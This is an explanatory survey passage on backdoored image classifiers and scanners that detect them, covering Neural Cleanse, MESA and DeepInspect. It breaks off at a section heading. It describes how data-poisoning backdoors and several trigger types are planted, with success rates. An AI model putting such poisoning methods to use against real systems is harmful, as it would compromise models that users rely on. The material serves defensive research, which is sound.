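# Generative models of trigger distributions for detecting backdoored image classifiers

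## Backdoors and the search for a single trigger

A backdoored image classifier is a neural network that labels ordinary pictures correctly but assigns any picture carrying a particular mark, the trigger, to a class that an attacker chose. Someone who receives a trained network from a stranger can check it with a backdoor scanner, a program that tries to determine whether the network has a backdoor. Most scanners try to reconstruct a trigger from the network, one candidate per class. A smaller group trains or steers a generative model to produce many candidate triggers, then uses them to assess the network.

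The problem comes from outsourced training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who sends a network design and a dataset to a contractor, or who downloads a pretrained network from a public repository. The user checks the result by measuring its accuracy on held-out images. A dishonest contractor can meet the accuracy target and still add behaviour the user never asked for.

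### Planting a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding doctored images to the training set. For example, with MNIST, a collection of 28×28 grayscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, an attacker might choose 4 as the target class and a 4×4 white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The attacker pastes the square onto some of the training images and labels each of those images 4, whatever digit it shows. A network trained on the clean and doctored images together classifies clean digits normally but classifies images with the white square in that corner as 4.

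Wang, Yao and colleagues built a network of this kind in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). It classified 98.54% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 98.88% for a network trained without poison. With the white square added, it assigned 99.90% of test images from other classes to the target class. This percentage is called the attack success rate. The source class of an image that carries the trigger is its true class, so a 7 with the square has source class 7 and target class 4.

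A drop of a third of a percentage point in accuracy would be too small to raise suspicion. Gu and colleagues had found a similarly small effect on MNIST with a trigger of one bright pixel. They trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs of source and target digit, and the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. An attacker may also need to poison only a tiny share of the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues reached an attack success rate above 90% with only about 50 doctored images among some 600,000 photographs of faces, and their attacker knew nothing about the network or the rest of the data. Poisoning is the most common route, but *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) also lists attacks through model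 weights, software libraries and hardware.

Backdoors differ from adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that flip the prediction of a network nobody has tampered with. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that an adversarial perturbation works only on the image for which the attacker computed it, while a trigger works on arbitrary images. The distinction is not always this clear, because a normally trained classifier can also be fooled by one pattern across many images. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues found a single pattern of 822 changed pixels that made such a classifier label 70% of unseen loggerhead turtle pictures as kangaroos. They call such patterns natural backdoors. A working trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, and a scanner needs further evidence.

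### What the scanner can see

The scanner must determine whether a delivered network is backdoored without access to the trigger or the poisoned data. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the network, a set of correctly labelled clean images and enough computing power to run optimizations. Testing every possible trigger is infeasible, since there are 256¹⁶ (about 3 × 10³⁸) different 4×4 grayscale patches, even before counting their possible positions. The scanner must instead work backwards from the network to a trigger, a procedure known as trigger inversion.

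How it can do that depends on its access to the network:

- White-box access means that the scanner can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would move the output.
- Score-only access means that it can submit images and read the probability of every class, but has no gradients.
- Label-only access leaves it with the predicted class and nothing else. A candidate trigger that lifts the target class from 1% to 40% may then look no different from one that does nothing.

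Neural Cleanse needs white-box access. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes a developer who has only a third party's network, limited data, and the ability to run images forward through the network. The method searches for a trigger that maximizes a smoothed version of the attack success rate. Smoothing helps because the raw rate counts only flipped images, so it can't distinguish a candidate that nearly works from one that is far from working.

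### Neural Cleanse, step by step

Suppose somebody wants one fixed change that turns every digit into a 4. On a clean network the change has to be large, because it must override the strokes of all the 0s, 1s and 7s. On the backdoored network 16 pixels are enough. Wang and colleagues write δ(t) for the smallest change that sends all images to class t, and |T| for the size of the attacker's trigger. If t is the target class, then

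δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i.

The left half follows from the definitions if the trigger works on all images. The right half depends on the attacker keeping the trigger small, which an attacker who wants to stay hidden will probably do.

Estimating δ requires a formula for adding a trigger to an image. Neural Cleanse splits the trigger into a mask m and a pattern Δ. For the pixel in row i and column j, and for colour channel c, the stamped image x′ is

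x′(i,j,c) = (1 − m(i,j)) · x(i,j,c) + m(i,j) · Δ(i,j,c).

The pattern holds colours, and the mask m sets how far they overwrite each pixel of the original image, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (completely replaced). The white square on MNIST corresponds to a mask with 16 ones and 768 zeros. An attacker's mask usually holds only zeros and ones, but the scanner's mask can also take values in between, because gradient descent adjusts it in small steps.

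For a candidate class t, the scanner then looks for the m and Δ that minimize

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · Σ |m(i,j)|

over a set of clean images x. Here f is the network and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives class t a low probability. The first term therefore rewards triggers that work. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its absolute values, and it penalizes triggers that cover a lot of the image. Without it there would be a useless solution, namely to set the mask to 1 everywhere and paint a perfect 4 over every image. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the run so that the trigger still flips more than 99% of the clean images.

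The scanner repeats this optimization with each class as the possible target, so MNIST's ten classes yield ten masks. If an outlier test finds that one mask is far smaller than the rest, the scanner flags the network as backdoored and reports that mask's class as the target. On the MNIST network, the recovered trigger was in the same corner as the real one, with a mask norm of 12 against the original 16. A few pixels were missing because the penalty removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor.

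In all six backdoored networks of the main experiment, the target class had a much smaller mask than any other class. This is good evidence that the method worked on the attacks of that time. But their triggers covered only about 1% to 7% of the image, so the experiment did little to test the method's assumption that triggers are small. When the same researchers tried large enough patches, the difference in mask size disappeared.

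Running one optimization per class is slow when there are many classes. For a face recognition network with 1,283 identities, each optimization took 14.6 seconds, and the full set took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by running every optimization briefly, then finishing only the promising ones and a random sample for comparison.

The recovered trigger can also be used to repair the backdoored network. The method stamps this trigger on some clean training images, keeps the correct labels and fine-tunes the network on the result for one pass. On MNIST, this cut the success rate of the attacker's own trigger from 99.90% to 0.57%.

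According to Tao and colleagues, most later scanners that invert triggers build on this objective. They add that the mask m and the pattern Δ are hard to optimize together because the formula multiplies them, so the search can settle in a local optimum where the trigger is much larger than the smallest one that works. One reason, which follows from the formula, is that the gradient with respect to the pattern is close to zero wherever the mask is, so the colours there barely change.

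### Triggers of other kinds

The mask-and-pattern formula exactly describes a fixed patch, such as those used in BadNets. The TrojanNN attack, introduced in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), also uses a more or less fixed patch, but creates it differently. The attacker starts with a network someone else has trained, chooses a few internal neurons, and tunes the pixels inside a stamp (an Apple logo, in one example) until those neurons respond strongly. The attacker then retrains the later layers to tie the neurons to the target class. The attacker doesn't need the original training data, because model inversion can produce a substitute. Starting from an averaged picture, the attacker adjusts the pixels until the network confidently assigns the picture to a given class, and repeats this for every class.

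Several different patches may also activate the same backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic sign classifier with nine triggers, each a white square in a different position, all leading to the same target class. Each square worked more than 90% of the time, but a single optimization for that class finds only one of the nine. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) varies both the pattern and the location of the trigger.

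Blended triggers spread over the whole picture. Chen and colleagues mixed a key image k, in one case a Hello Kitty cartoon, into each photograph x at a ratio α:

x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x.

This is the Neural Cleanse formula with a mask equal to α everywhere, so in principle the search could find it. However, the mask has a large L1 norm even when the overlay is faint. With α at 0.2 on a 28×28 image, the norm is about 157, roughly ten times that of the white square, although a person might well notice the square first.

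Sample-specific triggers violate the formula's assumption that all images share one pattern. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) define the term strictly to mean that no two different images carry the same trigger. In their attack, SSBA, an encoder network hides a short text string in each image as faint noise. The string can be the same for every image, but the noise depends on the image. The attacker only has to poison the training data.

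Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, achieve something similar with more control over training. Their attacker trains the classifier together with a network that generates a new pattern for each image. The attacker also trains the classifier on correctly labelled images that carry another image's pattern, so that it learns to ignore mismatches. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, matching patterns triggered the backdoor 99.32% of the time, while the classifier still labelled 88.16% of the mismatched images correctly. There may therefore be no single small pattern that works on every image, which is what Neural Cleanse searches for.

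*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth warp of the whole image as the trigger instead of adding a pattern. The warp is the same for every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce them. The first versions were easier to detect because the networks had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping, which Neural Cleanse found. Nguyen and Tran fixed this by also training the networks on other, randomly altered warps with correct labels, so that only the chosen warp acted as a trigger.

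A backdoor can also use the same trigger for every image but only work on images from one source class. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) calls this a partial backdoor. Neural Cleanse can handle it by running a separate search for each pair of source and target class. Wang and colleagues did this successfully on MNIST, but it multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

### Generative models

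Instead of running a separate search for each class and getting one pattern from each search, a scanner can use a trigger generator, a model that outputs candidate triggers from random noise, a class label, an input image or some combination of these. This generator is part of the scanner, whereas the network that generates patterns in the input-aware attack belongs to the attacker.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that turns random noise into images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. Training alternates between the two, so the generator learns to produce images that an improving discriminator misclassifies as real.

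A diffusion model learns to remove varying amounts of added noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps. An outside signal, such as a classifier's gradient, can steer each step.

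## Why one backdoor answers to many triggers

Neural Cleanse repairs a backdoored classifier with a single recovered pattern, which should only work if that pattern is similar enough to the attacker's trigger. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) backdoored a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single 3×3 trigger and repeated the trigger inversion from different random starting points. The recovered triggers varied widely, and many had a higher attack success rate than the original.

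One proposed explanation is that a classifier poisoned with one trigger generalizes to others, much as it generalizes from the cats in its training set to other cats. A 3×3 patch with three colour channels consists of 27 numbers, so every possible patch is a point in a 27-dimensional space. The attacker's trigger is one of these points, and many other points activate the same backdoor. The valid trigger distribution is the distribution over all working triggers, weighted by how well each one works.

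Qiao and colleagues' case for modelling the distribution can be set out as four claims:

1. Repeated inversion of the same backdoor gives different triggers that work.
2. These triggers form a continuous set in the space of all patches.
3. Some of them work better than the attacker's trigger, so an optimizer has no reason to end up at the original.
4. Repair with a single recovered trigger may therefore leave the original working.

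If this is right, a defender should repair the classifier with many triggers drawn from the whole distribution, because a generator that covers every valid trigger also covers the attacker's.

### Do other triggers really work?

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) give the best independent support for the first and third claims in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. They made new triggers for backdoored classifiers without seeing the original trigger or the training data. They first built a smoothed version of the classifier, which takes a majority vote over many copies of each image that have been noised and then denoised. When they altered images until the smoothed version misclassified them, blotches of colour appeared. A person then cropped one of these blotches, or copied its colour, to make a 30×30 patch.

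On six backdoored ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes, such patches always succeeded more often than the attacker's own trigger. In one five-class example, the new patch succeeded on 89.2% of images and the original on 72.6%. That original was rather weak and so easier to beat, but the new patches also did better on the two-class networks, where the originals succeeded on 90% to 94% of images.

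Such patches seem to depend on the planted backdoor, unlike the natural backdoor patterns that Tao and colleagues found in normally trained classifiers. In a user study by Sun and colleagues, participants who knew some machine learning but nothing about backdoors applied the method to a mix of clean and backdoored classifiers. Their patches succeeded 97% of the time on the backdoored classifiers and 6% on the clean ones. All of this evidence concerns patch triggers, though, because the method doesn't extend directly to warps or blended overlays.

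Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, found that a backdoor can also generalize very narrowly. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a 3×3 black and grey square, always in the same corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels from their original value of 128 also cut it sharply, but brightening them didn't reduce it. The attacker's trigger can thus be close to an edge of the valid region. Position didn't matter in this way for Qiao and colleagues because their attack placed the trigger at random locations during training.

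Newer work mostly supports the first two claims, with some limits. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that use a trigger at a different intensity from the one used in training. They report that a trigger trained at intensity 1.0 had a success rate of 99.65% at the same intensity and 91.62% at 0.7. This is what we would expect from a continuous set of triggers, at least along one direction.

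Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, built an attack that exploits this effect. The attacker poisons the training data with one trigger and later uses related triggers that the classifier has never seen. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the unseen triggers succeeded 92.9% to 99.9% of the time on average, across five datasets and five network designs. However, Feng and colleagues had optimized the training trigger to generalize, and the success rates of most older attacks in their comparison fell further when the trigger changed.

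They also measured the limits of this generalization. The family lies in a limited subspace around the training trigger, and the attacker keeps only variants that produce similar internal features in a separate surrogate network. Without this filter, random variants from the subspace succeeded 75.0% of the time. Variants from outside the subspace succeeded 10.1% of the time, about chance for ten classes. So there seems to be a bounded region of working triggers, and similarity in the network's internal features appears to matter more than similarity in pixels.

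Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this happens because a network compresses images into a much smaller set of internal features, so many different pixel changes can cause the same shift in those features. They estimated the shift by comparing the average features of clean images with those of the same images carrying the trigger. They then moved the features of clean CIFAR-10 images in that direction without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

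Abad and colleagues' second experiment is less convincing. They searched for small pixel changes that push an image in the same direction, and on CIFAR-10 the classifier assigned 92% to 100% of the changed images to the target class. But the search computes a new change for every image, and similar searches also work on ordinary classifiers. The researchers didn't run their search on clean classifiers for comparison, so some or all of these "alternative triggers" could be plain adversarial perturbations. They leave it to future work to build a single alternative trigger that works across images.

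### Why an ordinary GAN can't learn the distribution

A GAN's discriminator needs real examples, but the defender doesn't know any triggers, and even the attacker knows only one. Variational autoencoders, another common kind of generative model, have the same problem because they also learn from examples.

The defender can measure the success rate of any candidate patch, but can't try all 10⁶⁵ or so of them. Markov chain Monte Carlo explores a space by a guided random walk, but Qiao and colleagues rule it out as impractical in so many dimensions. The defender could instead run single-trigger optimization thousands of times and train a GAN on the results, but this would be slow, and the sample would be biased towards patches where gradient descent tends to stop.

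Qiao and colleagues therefore need a generator that can learn from a test alone. Their method is the max-entropy staircase approximator, or MESA.

### How MESA works

Let x be a candidate trigger and F(x) its attack success rate, a number between 0 and 1. Let f(x) be the density of the valid trigger distribution at x. MESA assumes that a trigger with a higher success rate also has a higher density, which means that

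F(x) = g(f(x))

for some strictly increasing function g. In the simplest case the density is proportional to the success rate, and g is a straight line.

MESA then cuts F into levels. For N levels, the thresholds are βᵢ = i/N, and each threshold defines a set of triggers that beat it:

Xᵢ = {x : F(x) > βᵢ}.

These sets are nested. Every trigger that works more than 80% of the time also works more than 50% of the time, so raising the threshold shrinks the set.

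MESA trains a separate generator Gᵢ for each threshold to turn random noise z into a trigger. The triggers must stay inside Xᵢ and should otherwise be spread as widely as possible, as measured by their entropy h. Among all distributions on a region of volume V, the uniform one has the highest entropy, log V. A generator that maximizes entropy inside Xᵢ therefore produces every trigger in the set with the same density, 1/Vᵢ.

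The last step stacks these flat distributions into a staircase. To draw a trigger, MESA picks generator i with probability γᵢ and then samples from it. The weights are

γᵢ ∝ e^h(Gᵢ) / g′(g⁻¹(βᵢ)),

where g′ is the slope of g and h(Gᵢ) is the entropy of the generator's output. The numerator equals the volume Vᵢ, because the entropy is log Vᵢ. It cancels the density 1/Vᵢ, so that without the denominator every set would add a step of the same height. A trigger's total height would then depend on how many thresholds it beats, which is its success rate rounded down to the nearest level. The denominator adjusts the step heights so that the staircase follows the density f instead of the success rate F. As N grows, the staircase approaches f.

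### An example in one dimension

Suppose a trigger is a single number x between 0 and 1, and its success rate is a tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1:

F(x) = 1 − |2x − 1|.

The area under the tent is 1/2. If the density is proportional to the success rate, it must be f(x) = 2F(x) to integrate to 1, so its peak is 2. With N = 4, the thresholds are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. No trigger succeeds more than 100% of the time, so the last set is empty and MESA skips it. The slope of g is constant here, so each weight is proportional to the length of its set.

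| Threshold | Set where F is higher | Length | Density of the generator | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.875 | 0.75 | 4/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.25 | 4 | 1/6 |

Multiplying density by weight gives 2/3 in every row. The mixture has a density of 2/3 where x's success rate exceeds only the lowest threshold, 4/3 where it exceeds two, and 2 in the middle, where it exceeds all three. The peak matches the true density. The mixture assigns no density to the two outer ends, where triggers succeed at most 25% of the time and which contain 6.25% of the true distribution.

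The weights depend on how the density is defined. If it were proportional to the square of the success rate, the same formula would give weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The classifier's properties do not determine which definition to use, and Qiao and colleagues say that the relation between density and success rate can be chosen arbitrarily.

### From the theory to a working program

The exact procedure isn't computable for a real classifier, so the working version of MESA replaces several of its parts.

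The success rate F has no useful gradient, so MESA instead uses the probability the classifier assigns to the target class on images stamped with the candidate trigger. It also replaces the strict rule that a generator must stay inside Xᵢ with a hinge loss, max(0, βᵢ − F(Gᵢ(z))), which is zero for any trigger above the threshold βᵢ and grows as a trigger falls below it. Strengthening a trigger that is already above the threshold doesn't reduce this loss, so training can spread the generator's outputs over more of Xᵢ.

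Entropy is also hard to measure in 27 dimensions. MESA estimates it through mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If different noise always leads to different triggers, a trigger reveals a lot about the noise that produced it. If the generator has collapsed onto one trigger, the output reveals nothing. A second network T, called the statistics network, receives pairs of a trigger and a noise vector. It learns to give high scores to true pairs (x, z), where z produced x, and low scores to pairs (x, z′) with unrelated noise z′. The estimate is

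Î = E[T(x, z)] − log E[exp T(x, z′)],

where E stands for the average over many pairs. This quantity is a lower bound on the mutual information. The full loss for each generator is

L = max(0, βᵢ − F(Gᵢ(z))) − α · Î,

and α sets how much the spread counts. Training alternates between improving T and improving the generator.

Qiao and colleagues justify the swap on the grounds that mutual information equals entropy when the generator is deterministic. This holds for discrete outputs, but for continuous ones like these the true mutual information is infinite, and Î stays finite only because T is a network of limited capacity. The term is safer to read as a reward for variety than as a measurement of log Vᵢ. The difference matters little in practice because the working version doesn't use the entropies as weights. It leaves g undefined, uses a few hand-picked thresholds, and either uses one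 generator or mixes several equally. In the one-dimensional example, equal weights would raise the peak from 2 to about 2.44, so strong triggers would be sampled somewhat too often.

The approximations behave roughly as intended. Qiao and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.8 and tried three values of α. When α was too small, the generator produced only a few distinct triggers, much like single-trigger optimization. When α was 10, the triggers spread so widely that many no longer worked. When α was 0.1, the generators for thresholds 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 produced mostly nested sets of triggers, as the theory requires.

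### Repairing 51 backdoored classifiers

The main experiment tests the fourth claim, that repair with one recovered trigger is unreliable. Qiao and colleagues could not test every 3×3 trigger, so they used only black and white pixels, which gives 2⁹ = 512 patterns. Dropping patterns that were rotations, reflections or colour inversions of others left 51. They then took a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned a separate backdoored copy for each trigger on data with 1% of the images poisoned. Before repair, the triggers succeeded 92.3% to 99.8% of the time.

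The defence first runs MESA on all ten classes to find the target class. For every other class, the generated triggers succeeded less than 5.8% of the time on average. The defence then fine-tunes the classifier much as Neural Cleanse does, but with triggers from the generator. For comparison, Qiao and colleagues directly optimized the pixels of a single patch instead of using the generator, and repeated this ten times per classifier.

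| Repair with | Success of the attacker's trigger afterwards |
|---|---|
| Triggers from MESA, threshold 0.9 | 1.2% to 5.9%, average 3.4% |
| One recovered trigger | 2.4% to 51.4% |
| The attacker's own trigger | average 2.4% |

Clean accuracy didn't suffer. For some of the 51 triggers, a single recovered patch worked about as well as MESA. For others, results varied widely between runs, and in the worst run the attacker's trigger still succeeded more than half the time. The MESA range is for the best threshold, which a real defender couldn't identify without the attacker's trigger. With the other thresholds or an equal mixture, the attack success rate stayed below 9.1% for all 51 triggers.

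The recovered distributions suggest why a search for a single patch can fail. For a checkerboard trigger, MESA found two groups of working triggers, one around the checkerboard and one around its inverse, with transitional patterns between them. A search that ends at the inverse gives a poor substitute for the original. The transitional patterns are weaker evidence that the working triggers form a continuous set, because the generator is a continuous function of its noise and its outputs always form one connected set, even if the working triggers don't.

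It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the generator. The equal mixture repaired each classifier with only ten triggers in total. Ten patches from ten separate optimizations might have done nearly as well, but Qiao and colleagues used their ten patches only one at a time. The experiment shows that several varied triggers work better than a single trigger, but not that modeling the distribution is necessary.

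Single-trigger repair sometimes works. Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 classifiers backdoored by three different attacks with fixed triggers. It cut the success rate of the attacker's trigger from at least 95.6% to at most 1.4%, although clean accuracy on one network fell from 91.9% to 83.3%. The fourth claim therefore holds for some triggers and training set-ups but not all.

A low success rate for the original trigger may also be too weak a test of repair. Abad and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 classifiers with two recent methods that don't need the trigger. The original triggers' success rates dropped to between 8% and 21%, but the per-image search described above still reached the target class 63% to 87% of the time. They conclude that the backdoor survives inside the network, though the missing comparison with clean classifiers weakens this conclusion too. They also tried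 to repair classifiers with the perturbations themselves, but for three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, the perturbations still succeeded more than 95% of the time afterwards. Ordinary adversarial perturbations would probably do much the same, since a short round of fine-tuning rarely stops them from working. Still, MESA's repaired classifiers might also respond to other triggers, since Qiao and colleagues only tested the attacker's trigger after repair. Running MESA again on those classifiers would have been a simple way to check.

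### What MESA has to know in advance

Like Neural Cleanse, MESA needs white-box access and clean images. Qiao and colleagues used 8,000 labelled test images for the search and the repair. The defender must also give MESA the approximate size of the trigger and the rule for applying it, such as overwriting a square of pixels at a random location. Neural Cleanse finds the size and position through its mask. In their experiments, Qiao and colleagues gave MESA the exact size and the correct rule, so the results don't show what happens when the defender guesses wrong. They suggest adding a transparency value for each pixel, which would let the generator learn triggers of any shape up to a maximum size. MESA also has to train new generators for every candidate class, whereas DeepInspect, another scanner from 2019, uses one generator that takes the class as an input.

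The four NeurIPS reviews of *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) are favourable overall but raise several objections, including some of these points. One reviewer noted that black and white patches look nothing like the colours of CIFAR-10 images, and that always using class 0 as the target ignores differences between classes. The paper's appendix partly addresses this by testing ten random-colour triggers on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, with random target classes for CIFAR-100. After repair, these triggers succeeded only about 2% of the time.

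Another reviewer called the assumed link between success rate and density "somewhat idealistic", though reasonable for this task. The density has no meaning apart from this assumption, which weakens the objection somewhat. The same reviewer asked whether the defender has to know where the trigger goes. In the published version, the defender knows only that the location is random, but a real defender can't count on knowing even that.

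In the most serious objection in the reviews, a reviewer worried that the method would only work when the set of possible triggers is small, since the computation might grow in proportion to that set. Sun and colleagues later ran MESA on their ImageNet classifiers, where a 30×30 colour patch has 2,700 numbers, compared with 27 for a 3×3 patch. Its triggers succeeded between 35.9% and 65.3% of the time, and on all six classifiers they were weaker than the attacker's trigger. Patches cropped at random succeeded only 8% to 20% of the time, so MESA had learned something about the backdoor. Sun and colleagues were testing MESA as a rival to their own method, and its success rates depend on the chosen thresholds. Even so, this is the opposite of the result on 3×3 patches, where many recovered triggers were stronger than the original.

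## Generators that take a target class and random noise

MESA trains new generators for every class it checks. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, proposed a scanner that trains one generator for all classes. The generator G takes a random noise vector z and a candidate target class t, and outputs a candidate trigger:

Δ = G(z, t).

A conditional generator takes a class label as one of its inputs, so a scanner can use the same network to generate triggers for any class. On MNIST, for example, applying the trigger G(z, 4), where z is random noise, to an image of any digit should make the classifier label it as a 4.

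Δ has the same dimensions as the classifier's input, and the scanner adds it to the image pixel by pixel. Unlike Neural Cleanse, this method uses no separate mask, and unlike MESA, it doesn't require the defender to supply the trigger's size or position. A small patch is a Δ that is zero almost everywhere. For the white square on MNIST, Δ adds full brightness to 16 pixels in the bottom right corner, which is nearly always black in the original images.

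DeepInspect doesn't need clean images, because it uses model inversion to make substitutes. It makes 10,000 images per classifier, according to Chen (2022) in *Towards Holistic Secure and Trustworthy Deep Learning*.

### The three losses

Let D be the classifier under inspection. The aim is that D(x + G(z, t)) = t for any image x, and DeepInspect trains G on a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_trigger + γ₁ · L_GAN + γ₂ · L_pert.

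The first loss is the cross-entropy that Neural Cleanse also uses. If p(t) is the probability that D assigns to the target class on the changed image, then

L_trigger = E[−log p(t)],

where E stands for the average over images.

The second is

L_GAN = E[(D_prob(x + G(z, t)) − 1)²].

Chen and colleagues describe L_GAN as the usual adversarial loss of a GAN, which should make the changed image indistinguishable from the original. But a GAN's discriminator outputs how likely an image is to be real, and an image classifier has no such output. The paper doesn't define D_prob, which is most naturally read as the probability of the target class. L_GAN would then reward the same thing as L_trigger, and only the limit on the trigger's size would keep the changed image close to the original.

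That limit comes from the third loss,

L_pert = E[max(0, ‖G(z, t)‖₁ − τ)],

where ‖G(z, t)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the changes and τ is a threshold that the defender chooses. This is a hinge loss like MESA's, but it applies to the size of the trigger instead of its success rate. Neural Cleanse always rewards a smaller mask, whereas here a trigger below τ gains nothing by shrinking further.

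Chen and colleagues choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the generator's triggers reach an attack success rate of at least 95%. To see why the weights need tuning, suppose (with invented numbers) that τ is 16, both weights are 0.1, and a class without a backdoor needs a trigger of size 90.

- A trigger of size 90 that reaches the class with probability 0.99 has a loss of about 7.41, almost all of it for size.
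- A trigger of size 16 that leaves the class at probability 0.001 has a loss of about 7.01, almost all of it for failing.

With γ₂ at 0.1, training would favour the trigger that fails. Halving γ₂ to 0.05 cuts the working trigger's loss to 3.71, so training favours that trigger instead. DeepInspect needs working triggers for the ordinary classes too, because it later compares trigger sizes across classes to find one that is unusually small.

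The paper gives no values for the weights or τ, and it doesn't specify whether the 95% applies to every class or only to the average. For a network with 2,622 classes, the largest that Chen and colleagues tested, the average could be 95% even with complete failure on 131 classes.

### One training step

1. The scanner takes a batch of substitute images x and draws random noise z.
2. It picks a target class t at random from all the classes.
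3. The generator turns z and t into a trigger Δ, and the scanner adds Δ to the images.
4. The classifier processes the changed images, and the scanner computes L from the output probabilities and the size of Δ.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient of L through the classifier to each pixel of Δ, and from there to the weights of G.
6. The optimizer updates the weights of G and leaves the classifier unchanged.

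The fifth step uses the classifier's gradients, although Chen and colleagues call their method black-box.

If the randomly drawn class is 4 on the backdoored MNIST network, brightening the bottom right corner raises the probability of 4 on every image. The gradient therefore strengthens Δ there, while the size penalty weakens it elsewhere. If the next step draws class 7, no such shortcut exists, and G has to produce a larger change. G uses the same weights for both classes and distinguishes them only by the input t.

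### How this differs from a GAN

Chen and colleagues train a single network, the generator, on a fixed loss. They call it a conditional GAN with the inspected classifier as the discriminator, but unlike an ordinary discriminator, the classifier does not train on real triggers and its weights stay fixed.

In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) had already used this arrangement to attack ordinary image classifiers. Their generator turns noise into a faint pattern that makes a frozen classifier mislabel most images, without aiming for a particular class. They point out that training is simpler than for a GAN because it doesn't involve two networks with conflicting objectives.

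However, a frozen classifier can't correct the generator the way a discriminator does. If a GAN is trained on cats and dogs but its generator produces only one cat image, the discriminator can learn to reject that image, which pushes the generator towards others. This doesn't always work, and GANs are known for failing to reproduce part of their training data, but it creates some pressure towards variety. In DeepInspect, a trigger that works at one training step works equally well at every later step, however often the generator repeats it.

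The classifier's predictions also don't distinguish a planted trigger from any other change that flips them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a generator can learn working triggers for a clean classifier too, so their scanner relies on trigger size.

### Does the generator learn a distribution?

According to Chen and colleagues, the generator G learns the probability distribution of potential triggers. Two surveys, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), describe the method similarly. The loss doesn't support this description, because none of its terms rewards variety among the triggers.

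For a fixed target class t, the loss of a single trigger, L(Δ), depends on the trigger and the images but not on the noise z that produced it. The generator's loss for the class is the average of L(Δ) over all the triggers it outputs, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. So if Δ* is the trigger with the lowest loss, a generator that outputs Δ* for every z is optimal. It still has to use t, since different classes need different triggers. Researchers call this kind of failure "collapse".

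Suppose only two triggers work for some class, with losses of 0.10 and 0.12. A generator that always outputs the first has a loss of 0.10. A generator that outputs each half the time has an average loss of 0.11, so training pushes it towards outputting only the first.

An explicit entropy term, which MESA has, changes this result. If training minimizes the average loss minus α times the entropy, the best distribution gives each trigger a probability

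p(Δ) ∝ exp(−L(Δ)/α).

When α is 0.1, the two triggers in the example get probabilities of about 55% and 45%. As α approaches zero, so does the worse trigger's probability. MESA's hinge loss is zero for every trigger above the success threshold, so the same formula gives all those triggers equal probability, as the theory requires.

DeepInspect's generator can collapse, but it won't necessarily do so. Once a trigger is smaller than τ and makes the classifier assign the target class a probability near 1, its loss is almost zero, so many different triggers may have nearly the same loss. An untrained generator gives different outputs for different noise, and some of that variety could remain after training because the loss doesn't strongly penalize it. How much remains would depend on the starting weights and the length of training.

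The closest experimental evidence comes from MESA, whose generator produced only a few distinct triggers when Qiao and colleagues set its entropy weight to 0. That generator was a small network producing 3×3 patches, so DeepInspect's larger generators may behave differently.

Mopuri and colleagues also warned that a generator trained only to fool the classifier might learn a limited set of patterns, so they added a diversity loss. This loss rewards the generator when two different generated patterns, applied to the same image, lead the classifier to output different probabilities.

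This exact loss wouldn't suit DeepInspect. Two triggers that both reach class 4 with near certainty give almost the same output probabilities, so rewarding a difference between those probabilities would work against L_trigger. Mopuri and colleagues also tried comparing inner-layer activations, which fooled the classifier about as often, but the results looked less varied. That version could in principle work with a target class, because two triggers can produce the same label with different inner activations.

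### Two meanings of "distribution"

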